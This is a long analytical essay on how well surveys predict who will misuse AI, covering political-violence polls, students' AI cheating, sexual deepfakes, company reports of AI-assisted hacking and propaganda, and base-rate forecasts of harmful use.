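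The objection to excluding people was nevertheless sound. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, show that dropping everyone who fails a test can bias an estimate, because the tests misclassify some people and those who remain may differ from those dropped. Their method instead corrects for errors in the test, and still produces lower estimates of support for violence than the published figures.

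Answers in later polls also vary with the wording. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 20% of Americans agreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), about 7% said it was acceptable to physically assault someone in support of a cause they agreed with. In Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025), less than 1% endorsed acts such as murdering a political opponent. Naming an act makes people consider what it involves. But a more specific question does not always lower the figure, since naming an enemy may remind people why they are angry. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the person they think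 does the country most harm.

### Asking people what they meant

On September 12, 2025, two days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the political scientist Ryan Kennedy tested a question from the Chicago Project on Security and Threats' *Understanding Support for Political Violence in America Survey* (2025). In that survey, 40% of Democrats had agreed that "the use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office". Kennedy put almost the same question to 520 Americans, and 33% of the Democrats among them agreed. An AI interviewer then asked each person a few open questions about how they had understood the question and what they had imagined when answering it.

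Kennedy reports in *Support for Violence in the U.S.* that 57% of the Democrats who agreed had meant legal means, such as impeachment, and 9% were unclear. About 35% had meant something illegal, but some of them were imagining a future in which the president refused to leave office. Only 17 people, or about 8% of the Democrats, seemed to think that what the president had already done justified violence. By this count, about three in four of those who agreed did not mean what reporters had taken them to mean.

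These respondents understood "force" differently from the people who wrote the question. They were not careless, so an attention test would not have caught them.

An AI model sorted the interviews, and Kennedy, who read all of them, thought it had labeled too many answers as violent. With only 17 people, a few joking or careless respondents would also matter. But people may soften their views when an interviewer asks them to explain, especially just after a political murder. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary from Kennedy's institute at Ohio State University, says the interviews seem to have shaped opinions. So the 8% may understate what people privately felt when they first answered and overstate how many would use violence.

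### Wintemute's yearly surveys

The most detailed surveys of willingness to commit political violence come from a team led by Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis. Every year since 2022, the team has surveyed the same large group of adults, whom the polling company Ipsos recruited from randomly chosen addresses. They ask each person whether violence is justified to achieve political aims such as stopping voter fraud or police violence. Those who think it is at least sometimes justified for any of the aims are then asked how willing they would be to use it themselves.

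*Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one aim fell from 32.8% in 2022 to 25.3% in 2023. In *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report 32.3% for 2024 and 35.6% for 2025. They had earlier reported 26.2% for 2024. Both 2024 figures use the same answers, but the later one is six points higher because it counts 20 aims instead of 17.

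A measure that counts anyone who says yes to at least one item will always grow as the list gets longer. It also collects mistakes. If each person had a 1% chance of wrongly ticking "usually justified" on each of 20 aims, and the mistakes were independent, 18% would do it at least once. Careless people make their mistakes in clusters, so the real effect would be smaller, but the other figures in the 2025 survey are so much lower that the 35.6% needs careful reading:

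| Answer in 2025 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 aims | 35.6% |
| Violence is usually or always justified "in general" for an important aim | 2.5% |
| Very or completely willing to damage property | 2.7% |
| Very or completely willing to injure someone | 1.8% |
| Very or completely willing to kill someone | 1.8% |

The last figure represents more than four million adults, while Westwood and colleagues cite 48 incidents of political violence in 2019. The gap does not prove that the answers were false, because the question was about a situation in which the person thought violence was justified, and that situation may never arise. But careless answers alone could easily produce a figure of 1.8%. Oddly, as many people said they were willing to kill as to injure, which is what one would expect if some of them had given the same answer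 to every question. It could also mean that a few people who accept violence accept every form of it.

As precautions, Wintemute and colleagues ignored answers such as "somewhat willing" and left out a neutral option, which some research suggests invites people to stop thinking. Westwood and colleagues added one to give careless people a harmless answer. The two teams were trying to prevent different mistakes. A neutral option can hide the views of people who are embarrassed, but without one, people who are not reading have to choose a side.

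Wintemute and colleagues accept that people who express support for violence will not necessarily commit it, but argue that attitudes still matter. They say research has firmly established a link between attitudes and violent behavior, though many things can intervene, including other people's disapproval. They think violence is less likely when the public openly rejects it. *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, from the same project, reports that nearly half of the small group who fully expected to fight if a civil war broke out were open to changing their minds if family or others urged them to.

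This is a reasonable case for tracking attitudes, and it does not depend on the 1.8% being accurate. If the share of careless respondents stays about the same, a change from year to year may be real even when every year's figure is too high. Support for violence rose slightly from 2024 to 2025, while willingness to kill fell slightly. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page lists a newer paper from the project that reports decreased support in mid-2026. The team has not compared respondents' answers with arrests or attacks, so these results cannot show whether the people who said they were willing are more likely to act. With perhaps a few dozen attacks a year in the whole country, a group of 8,000 would probably contain no attackers.

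### Who would create a hell?

David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues wanted to know whether people with fanatical beliefs might one day use advanced AI to make their enemies suffer on a vast scale, so their survey asked about an act that nobody can yet perform. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that they questioned 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia and analyzed the answers of 1,084.

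People counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they gave three matching answers. They had to agree with a statement endorsing eternal punishment, rating it at least 5 on a seven-point scale. They had to choose "forever", the last of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain. And they had to say that at least 1% of all people deserve this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
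|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that gives deserving people unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The researchers removed nearly two-thirds of the sample. They excluded people who failed two attention checks, said they had not answered honestly, gave an impossible year of birth or gave percentages that were far from adding up. A reader of the results objected that a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to think at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal agony, which looked more like random clicking than belief. One of Harris's co-authors replied that this figure came from a table of the unfiltered answers. After filtering, the top quarter of Chinese respondents gave answers of 10% or more. The reader answered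 that if so many Chinese respondents had been careless, some of those who remained probably were too.

Harris's main defense, that someone clicking at random would rarely meet all three conditions, is correct. A random answer has a three in seven chance of agreeing and a one in 11 chance of picking "forever", and almost any position on the percentage slider is above 1%. Even in a sample made up entirely of random answers, only about 4% would qualify, well short of 11%.

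But not all careless people answer at random. Someone who agrees with everything and always picks the last or highest option would qualify every time, and problematic respondents on online panels tend to agree. Harris also reports that the share who qualified stayed about the same when the team put back everyone they had excluded. The result therefore does not depend on the filters, but the excluded people must have qualified about as often as the rest, which is much more often than if they had clicked at random. Either they were sincere, and the filters removed many good answers, or they were careless in a way that favors extreme answers, and some of the people who passed the filters may have been too.

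Althaus and colleagues found that people who said they wanted to create a hell scored higher on a test of sadism and on questions about fanaticism, with correlations between .25 and .37. This would support their interpretation if the answers were sincere, but Westwood and colleagues found the same pattern among disengaged respondents, who gave high answers to questions about both aggression and violence.

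Even if every answer was sincere, it is hard to say what act the answers could predict. The first two statements are about what "we" or the world should have, so they measure approval. Only the third is about the respondent's own behavior, but it specifies no date, place or downside to acting, and it assumes an ability that nobody has. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect such answers to predict very little. In countries where most people already believe in hell, agreeing that it should exist may be a way to affirm that belief, and Althaus and colleagues point out that most believers would regard a human attempt to build one as blasphemy.

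The answers might predict things people actually have the chance to do, such as voting for harsher sentences or approving of torture, and a researcher could test that by following the same people. That test would not show what any of them would do with a powerful AI system, since a person who could really create such a place would have to plan it, hear the objections and see the victims. Althaus and colleagues call answers to such abstract questions notoriously unreliable and hope they do not reflect real commitments. The survey is better evidence that many people can hold a very cruel idea of justice than that a tenth of them would carry it out.

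### Tests of stated willingness to offend

Criminologists have studied willingness to commit ordinary crimes more directly. They typically describe a situation, such as leaving a bar after several drinks with the car parked outside, and ask people how likely they would be to drive home. Such questions specify the act and the setting, so they meet the matching principle far better than a question about violence in general.

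To test these answers, some researchers ask the same people months later whether they have committed the offense. Others compare the answers with offending around the same time, which is quicker but cannot show that the answers predict later behavior. For common offenses such as drunk driving and marijuana use, people who say they are likely to offend generally do offend more often. In 2004 the criminologist Greg Pogarsky reported that people who rated themselves more likely to drive drunk were more likely to break a rule during the study. This suggests that the answers capture a general readiness to break rules, although breaking a rule in a study is much less serious than committing a crime.

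These results concern ranking and are of little use for predicting how many people will offend. They also tend to rely on people's own reports of what they did, which, as in the exercise studies, can make answers look more predictive than they are. Someone willing to admit on one questionnaire that they would drive drunk is probably also willing to admit on the next that they did. Many respondents had probably also done these things before and were describing a habit, which they could not do for a crime they had never had the chance to commit.

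Serious crimes are even harder to study because they are rare. A study of 1,000 people can include plenty of drunk drivers, but it would need about 100,000 people to include even 10 who commit an act with a base rate of one in 10,000. Researchers can find offenders more easily by surveying people who have already been convicted, but those people answer after the crime and may adjust what they say they would do to fit what they did.

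### Methods for sensitive questions

Other methods address the opposite error, that people who would do harm may not admit it. One is the list experiment, which Nguyen and Goto used to study cheating with AI. It compares how many statements people say are true of them when the list includes the sensitive statement and when it doesn't.

Randomized response uses chance to protect people. Each person privately rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A yes doesn't incriminate anyone, because it may come from the die. On average, a sixth of people say yes because of the die and two-thirds answer the question, so researchers estimate the true share by subtracting 1/6 from the share of yeses and dividing the result by 2/3. If 30% say yes, the estimate is 20%.

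Both methods protect people by adding noise, which makes them much less precise. Suppose the true share is 1% and the researcher surveys 1,000 people, all of whom follow the instructions:

| Method | Margin of error (95%) | People needed to match the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.6 points | 1,000 |
| Randomized response with a die | ±3.5 points | about 33,000 |
| List experiment | ±12 points | about 400,000 |

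The figure for the list experiment assumes that people's counts typically differ from the average by about one item. Researchers can reduce this variation by choosing statements that are true of almost everyone or almost no one, but then a person's count may reveal the answer the method is supposed to hide.

Neither method removes careless answers, and a list experiment can increase the error they cause. People who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 average 2, while those who pick from 0 to 5 average 2.5. Careless respondents therefore raise the difference between the groups as much as if half of them had confessed. If 5% of respondents answer this way, the estimate will be 2.5 percentage points too high, even if nobody has done what the survey asks about. In randomized response, some people refuse to say yes when the die roll requires it because they don't want to appear guilty, which lowers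 the estimate.

These methods therefore suit sensitive behavior that is fairly common, such as student cheating, where a large share of cases go unreported out of shame and an error of a few percentage points matters little. For an act that one person in 1,000 would commit, even a method that drew out every confession would add fewer people to the count than careless respondents do. A survey about misuse of AI would gain more from asking about an invented tool and asking everyone who says yes to explain what they did.

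## Recorded misuse of AI and who commits it

Serious violence is too rare for researchers to check survey answers against what respondents go on to do, but some misuse of AI is easier to study. Cheating with AI is common and leaves traces in students' work. Researchers can survey victims of sexual deepfakes, which use AI to put a real person into a sexual image or video, and analysts can count visitors to deepfake websites. The main records of AI use in fraud, hacking and propaganda come from AI companies that have caught people misusing their products.

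### What students admit

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 international survey in which 95% of computing students did not find it ethical to have AI generate a complete assignment. But at one Dutch university, the number who thought it ethical to submit such work without understanding it rose during the 2023–24 academic year.

Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, surveyed a class of about 120 in an online master's program in computer science at Georgia Tech and received 66 responses, 49 of them usable. Of these 49 respondents, 28% admitted having used AI to generate code for an assignment when the teacher did not allow it, and 52% did not rule out doing so in future.

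Even if the 49 students had been a random sample, the share who would admit cheating could be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. But students chose whether to answer, so the sample was not random. The figure for the whole class would be 12% if none of the other 71 had cheated and 71% if all of them had. The 52% is even harder to use, since it might include students who thought cheating was only a remote possibility. At least 11 students left the option open without admitting to ever cheating, and Delphino did not follow them up.

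The only student who agreed to be interviewed said the course had no policy on AI, so the student may not have broken a rule. Delphino presents the study as a test of method and warns against treating the respondents as typical of computer science students.

A much larger survey produced a lower figure. In spring 2024 Igor Chirikov and colleagues questioned more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities, using an indirect method that made it easier to answer honestly. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, according to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls these numbers conservative, partly because students had to recognize that what they did was against the rules. He does not know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to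 cheat use AI more.

Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% said they used it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. Students between these two groups must include some who break the rule occasionally and some who are undecided, so neither figure is an estimate of how many cheat.

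### What students' work shows

Only one study described here compares what individual students said with what they did. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues examined the coursework of 70 undergraduates for signs that a chatbot had done most of the work. Between 41% and 70% of the students had used one this way at least once, depending on which signs the researchers counted. In a philosophy course, 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

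The method matters because software that claims to recognize AI writing is unreliable. *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, which may come from the same project, explains some of the signs. The researchers looked for clues that a student had pasted the question into a chatbot, and for hidden formatting code copied along with a chatbot's answer. Two people also read a sample of the answers. The researchers concluded that 28 of 77 students (36%) had let a chatbot answer at least one question, and called this an underestimate because the two readers saw only 15% of the answers. They did not tell students beforehand that they were studying AI use, so the study gave students no reason to behave better than usual.

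If the researchers wrongly suspected some students, a few of the denials were honest. A student who misunderstands a rule can also honestly deny breaking it. In *AIDetection* (2025), a teacher flagged essays with odd characters and shifts in style, in a class that allowed AI if students acknowledged it. Every student flagged for unacknowledged use had used AI. But most of the class struggled to apply the rule, and many did not think that Grammarly or Google's AI summaries counted. Other students understand the rule but justify exceptions. In *It's OK Because* (2026), an interview study, one student admitted that copying AI text could be unethical where a course banned it. The same student considered AI more acceptable for writing assignments, because they still had to revise the text to fit their own thoughts.

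Students seem to be more honest about using AI when admitting it carries no penalty. In the computing course described in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), students could use AI freely, and 7% said they had not used it. The markers estimated that 6% to 8% had not, though these were not necessarily the same students. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a visualization course that gave extra credit for disclosure, where 66% of the submissions for one assignment and 44% for the next reported using AI. The same course's labs banned students from having AI complete the work, and the teachers caught two or three students by hiding instructions in the text that only a chatbot would follow.

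The largest set of logs comes from ALEKS, an online system that more than 400 US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by moving things on the screen. After ChatGPT came out, the time unsupervised students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, while supervised students' time did not change. On a later test, the odds of getting a word problem right, again relative to graph problems, rose by 85% among unsupervised students and fell by 25% among supervised ones.

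This pattern is hard to explain without widespread use of AI, but the logs do not show how many students used it. If a chatbot halved the time a word problem took, a drop of 11.6% would mean that students used one on about 18% of those problems. If it saved only a quarter of the time, the figure would be about 43%.

Universities catch far fewer students cheating with AI than surveys or logs suggest. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 a year earlier. About two-thirds of the students in Chirikov's survey used AI, so 9% of users is about 6% of all students, or 12 times the British rate of proven cases. The countries and the questions differ. The British figures come from the Guardian's *Revealed*, which reports that 131 of 155 universities provided some data, but not all had records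 for every year or type of misconduct.

AI-written work is difficult to detect. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted unedited ChatGPT answers to a psychology exam and the markers did not notice, according to Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024). Yet 66% of students think a university would probably catch someone who submitted work written entirely by AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*. This belief may deter some of them, and if so, their answers about whether they would submit such work could change once they learned how rarely universities prove a case.

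### Sexual deepfakes

The broadest survey on this subject is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). It covered 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the US, Mexico, South Korea and Poland, in May and June 2023.

| What respondents reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Watched a sexual deepfake of a celebrity | 6.2% |
| Watched one of an ordinary person | 2.9% |
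| Made one | 1.0% |
| Threatened to share one | 1.0% |
| Shared one | 0.7% |
| Made, shared or threatened to share one | 1.8% |
| Had been a victim of any of these acts | 2.2% |

The typical respondent in every country chose the strongest level of disagreement when asked whether people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a fake video of them without permission. Respondents thought watching sexual deepfakes deserved criminal punishment the least, and sharing them deserved it much more. *Violation of my body*, by Brigham, Wei and colleagues, reports a similar order among 315 Americans, some of whom thought it more acceptable to seek out such content than to make or share it. The order of disapproval therefore roughly matched the order of behavior, with the least condemned act the most common. But watching is also the easiest act, so disapproval may not be why the others are rarer.

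So few people reported offending that careless answers could account for many of the reports. In a separate question, only 0.6% said they had made a deepfake of an ordinary person. Umbach and colleagues asked this only of the 28% of respondents who knew something about deepfakes, and the question left out celebrities, which may explain the lower figure. Oddly, as many people said they had threatened to share a deepfake as said they had made one, and men reported having been victims about twice as often as women, although other research suggests that women suffer most of this abuse. Respondents who say yes to everything would produce both results. However, the polling company removed respondents who rushed, and respondents had to answer several questions before they could report a deepfake.

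Shame and ignorance tend to lower the reported rates. Offenders and victims could both choose "prefer not to say", according to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which is based on the same survey. Some victims may also not know about the images, a possibility that worried one Danish respondent.

The survey is also old. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026) write in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* that people now need minimal technical skill to produce highly realistic images. The nearest thing to a newer count comes from Australian schools. For *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 students at three schools and found that 18.5% had shared a deepfake, 7.3% had made one and 6.8% had been the subject of one. In *Gender Differences in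 AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement*, Renzella, Bergh and colleagues (2026), from the same team, report that at two schools 23.2% of boys and 10.0% of girls had shared a deepfake, and 10.1% of boys and 4.0% of girls had made one. The gender difference in making deepfakes could be due to chance.

These figures are not comparable with the 1.0% of adults, because the schools' definition covered any fake video, image or audio of someone saying or doing something they had not, such as a fake video of a teacher singing. The surveys show that sharing is more than twice as common as making, so a question only about making deepfakes would miss most of the people who spread them.

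Website traffic suggests more interest than admissions alone do. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in September 2023 to 34 services that generate fake nude images. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Many visitors leave without uploading a photo, and one person can be counted several times. The traffic does not prove that the survey by Umbach and colleagues was badly wrong, since 1.0% of adults in the ten countries it covered would be more than five million people.

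A small number of makers can also do harm on a very large scale. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, hosted about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Such sites offer makers company and approval. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines how forums sustain the making of these images, and Umbach and colleagues cite a study in which Reddit users who discussed deepfakes generally supported the technology regardless of its consequences. A survey of the general public would reach few members of these communities, and its results would be weak evidence of their opinions.

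### Fraud, hacking and propaganda

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited. Much of the evidence on hacking comes from companies' reports on accounts they have shut down.

Most of the offenders in these reports were already doing this kind of work before they used AI. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, mainly to speed up research, translation and coding. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of the use by propaganda operations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In November 2025 Anthropic described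 a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them.

Some offenders depended on AI much more. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used the same agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Another was selling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and seemed unable to write it without AI. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills who had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. These people already wanted to commit the crime or were already committing it, and AI removed an obstacle. The reports rarely say whether someone had offended before, so they cannot show how many people AI has drawn into crime.

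Forums where criminals trade tools and advice provide evidence that does not depend on AI companies. The security firm Sophos searched four of them in 2023 and found much less discussion of AI than of cryptocurrency. Many members doubted that the AI tools were useful. The tools have improved greatly since then, so this is evidence of how offenders first reacted, not of what they do now.

Between December 2023 and June 2024, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about AI in politics for *Generative Propaganda* (2025). Those in Taiwan, and some in India, worked against propaganda as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Others in India made political content as consultants, influencers and advertisers. Many of those countering propaganda had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes during the 2024 elections but saw relatively few. The people making political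 content often chose to make the use of AI obvious, for example by giving a politician a cartoonish look, because they could persuade people without fooling them and faced less risk of a lawsuit.

One influencer had become more careful after an arrest, and several founders of AI companies said they had turned down "unethical" requests for fear of the law. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said the industry was so small that anyone who did something shady would not get work afterward. These people had reputations and careers to protect and knew that researchers might quote them, so they had reason to present themselves as scrupulous. But their explanation also fits what other people observed.

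The same fears did not restrain people who could abandon their online identities. Daepp and colleagues list networks of anonymous accounts, and "content farms" that build audiences to sell, among the main sources of manipulation. In India, operators still paid people to post messages, but used AI to vary the wording so that readers and software would not notice the coordination. Paid posting predated AI. One person hired an operation to post comments supporting her, then found that the same accounts had already posted for the party she opposed.

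### What the records miss

Company reports leave out misuse that nobody noticed. They also leave out most misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can run these models on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the prompts. Someone who expects a company to ban them has a good reason to use an open-weight model instead. The records therefore probably overrepresent offenders who were careless or who needed the most capable models.

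The finding that most offenders were already offending may partly reflect how companies look for them. Google's analysts started with hacking and propaganda groups they were already tracking. A beginner would be much harder to recognize among the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every week. If one user in 100,000 were committing serious crimes, 700 million users would include 7,000 offenders, far more than the companies have described in detail.

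Companies also choose which cases involving their own products to publish. Reporting a foiled attack can make a company look vigilant, while reporting a successful one can make its model look powerful or its safeguards look weak. Companies see what a user asked for, but often not whether anyone lost money or data as a result. They count accounts or networks, not people, so one offender with ten accounts can look like ten offenders.

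For the same reasons, nobody can say what share of the harm comes from a few offenders. Ordinary crime is highly concentrated: Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues studied nearly 10,000 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945 and found that 6% of them had committed just over half of the group's recorded offenses. The cases of the hacker who extorted 17 organizations and the one who got into 600 firewalls suggest that AI misuse may be similar, but companies tend to publish their most striking cases, so these two may not be typical.

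### Whether offenders resemble the people who say they are willing

Surveys can roughly identify the kind of student who cheats. Students who use AI every day admit to cheating nearly four times as often as those who use it monthly, and they have the most practice and opportunity. Surveys are much worse at identifying individual cheaters, since more than half of the students Rismanchian and colleagues found to be clear cases denied cheating. Some students who use AI against the rules feel uneasy about it, so a question about whether they approve of such use could miss them.

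Men were about 2.3 times as likely as women to say they had made a deepfake, and boys were more likely than girls to say they had shared one. No study described here compared people's answers with the images they made, so it is unknown whether the people who admit it are typical of those who do it.

In hacking, fraud and propaganda, the known offenders differ greatly from the people whom public surveys identify as willing to do harm. Many of the offenders work for governments, criminal businesses or paid networks. A hacker employed by a state uses AI because it is useful for the job, and might truthfully deny any personal wish to hurt anyone. Members of the public who say they would attack a company's computers mostly lack a reason, a target and a way to profit. The ransomware seller and the hacker described by Amazon are closer to the people a survey might find, since they had the motive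 before the skill. But such people are probably too rare to appear in a survey of a few thousand adults.

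## Forecasting who will deploy risky AI capabilities

Risky AI capabilities, such as automated hacking and realistic impersonation, are those whose use could seriously harm others. Few of the hackers and fraudsters whom AI companies have caught would stand out in a survey of the public, so counting the people who say they would use such capabilities is a poor way to forecast who will. Forecasters can do better by estimating several quantities separately and using surveys only for those that surveys can measure.

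### Four factors

The number of people who will use a capability to do harm in a given year is a product:

people who act = people with access × share able × share willing × share who act

Each percentage applies to the people left after the previous step. Suppose 10 million people can get a voice-cloning program, which a criminal could use to phone someone and pose as a relative in trouble. If 20% of them could run the scam competently, that leaves 2 million. If 0.5% of those are willing, that leaves 10,000, and if 10% of those try it within the year, 1,000 people act.

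Errors in the factors multiply. A forecaster who estimates all four factors at twice their true values will get a result 16 times too high. When errors go in different directions, they partly cancel, so if each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, the product will typically be off by a factor of about four.

| Factor | Best evidence | What a survey can add |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies' user counts | Use that companies cannot see, such as use of open-weight models |
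| Able | Trials in which people attempt a harmless version of the act | Little, since people who have never tried often misjudge their ability |
| Willing | Records of comparable past acts | Which groups are more willing than others |
| Act | Studies that follow the same people, for common acts | When people plan to act, if they will say so |

Access is the easiest factor to estimate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Ability is harder to estimate because it depends on which part of the act AI helps with. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomized trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all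 three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. A forecaster who relied on the computer tasks alone would greatly overestimate how many people could do the laboratory work.

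The product above counts people, but one person can do a great deal of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors in its hacking forecasts: the number of attackers, how many attacks each makes in a year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The hacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls would count once in the product above but hundreds of times in these forecasts.

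### From 15 people to 180,000

CivAI's web page *How Far Will AI Go?* demonstrates what AI systems will help people do and illustrates how harm could increase as more people become capable of causing it. CivAI estimates how many people could carry out a dangerous activity and assumes that 0.001% of them would. The last column below uses 12% instead, roughly the share of Americans, Britons and Pakistanis who endorsed eternal punishment in the survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*.

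| Year | Could do it | Would do it, at 0.001% | Would do it, at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30,000 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 2026 | 200,000 | 2 | 24,000 |
| 2028 | 1,500,000 | 15 | 180,000 |

The two forecasts for 2028 differ by a factor of 12,000, although they agree on how many people will be able to do harm. CivAI's share combines the last two factors of the product because it describes people who would go through with the act. The 12% measures approval and includes an unknown number of careless answers. Few of the sincere respondents would have a plan, a target or any wish to do the work themselves.

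For the forecasts to match, only one in 12,000 of the people who endorsed the punishment would have to act. Companies discount purchase intentions far less than that, but the record on violence suggests an even larger discount. The 2025 survey by Wintemute and colleagues implied that more than four million adults were willing to kill for a political aim, while the United States had 48 incidents of political violence in 2019. That is at most one incident a year for every 80,000 people who said they were willing. At that rate, 180,000 people would produce about two attacks a year.

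The discount of 80,000 is not necessarily right for other acts, because careless answers probably account for much of it and their share varies from survey to survey. But the measure of willingness still affects the result most. Estimates of access differ by a factor of two or so, and expert forecasts of the Active Site trial were wrong by a factor of five, while choosing the wrong measure of willingness can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

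Experts disagree most about quantities that have no upper limit. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists how much AI would raise each factor in one hacking scenario, the estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers can rise tenfold or a hundredfold.

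### Starting from past acts

A safer method is to start from the base rate among people who could already do something similar. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. It also reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year.

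At 10,000 a year, the United States would have about 300,000 such people within a 30-year career, so a million worldwide is a reasonable guess. If there were 24 attacks, all within the past 50 years, the rate is 24 attacks per 50 million person-years, or about one a year for every two million able people. At that rate, CivAI's 1.5 million people would carry out about 0.7 attacks a year, and 15 attacks would take about 20 years. CivAI does not say over what period its 15 people would act.

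The estimate that one million people had the necessary skill is the least certain number in this calculation. If only 300,000 had it, the rate per person was more than three times higher, and if three million had it, the rate was a third as high. The forecast for 1.5 million people therefore ranges from about one attack every four years to between two and three a year. Any undiscovered plots would raise the forecast.

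Surveys can then adjust the rate for differences between groups. Suppose half of the people who were able in the past were men, and AI brings in a new group that is 80% men. In the international survey of sexual deepfakes, men were 2.3 times as likely as women to say they had made one. If the same ratio held for attacks, the new group's rate would be

(0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.04 / 1.65 ≈ 1.24

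times the old one, and the forecast would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9 attacks a year. Larger differences have a surprisingly modest effect too. If some group is ten times as likely to act as everyone else, and its share of the able population rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate only doubles.

The forecast takes only the ratio between groups from the survey and takes the level from the historical record. Careless answers can distort even the ratio, as they did when they made the link between aggression and support for violence look much stronger than it was. Admissions of comparable past acts are therefore a better source for these ratios than stated willingness to do something unfamiliar. Allowing for a possible doubling, the forecast ranges from one attack every four years to five a year, with a best guess of about one a year.

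Forecasters have much more data on hacking, because there have been many successful and failed attacks. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how much AI would change each factor in that estimate, given its scores on two tests of hacking skill. The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but their method lets critics dispute a single estimate without rejecting the whole forecast.

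### When AI makes an act much easier

Base rates may be a poor guide to future misuse when a tool removes the main obstacle. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the idea that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the same argument. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, he imagines a "disturbed loner" with the abilities of a PhD virologist. Biologists have careers to lose and spent years in training, so their restraint may not predict how other people would act with the same skills.

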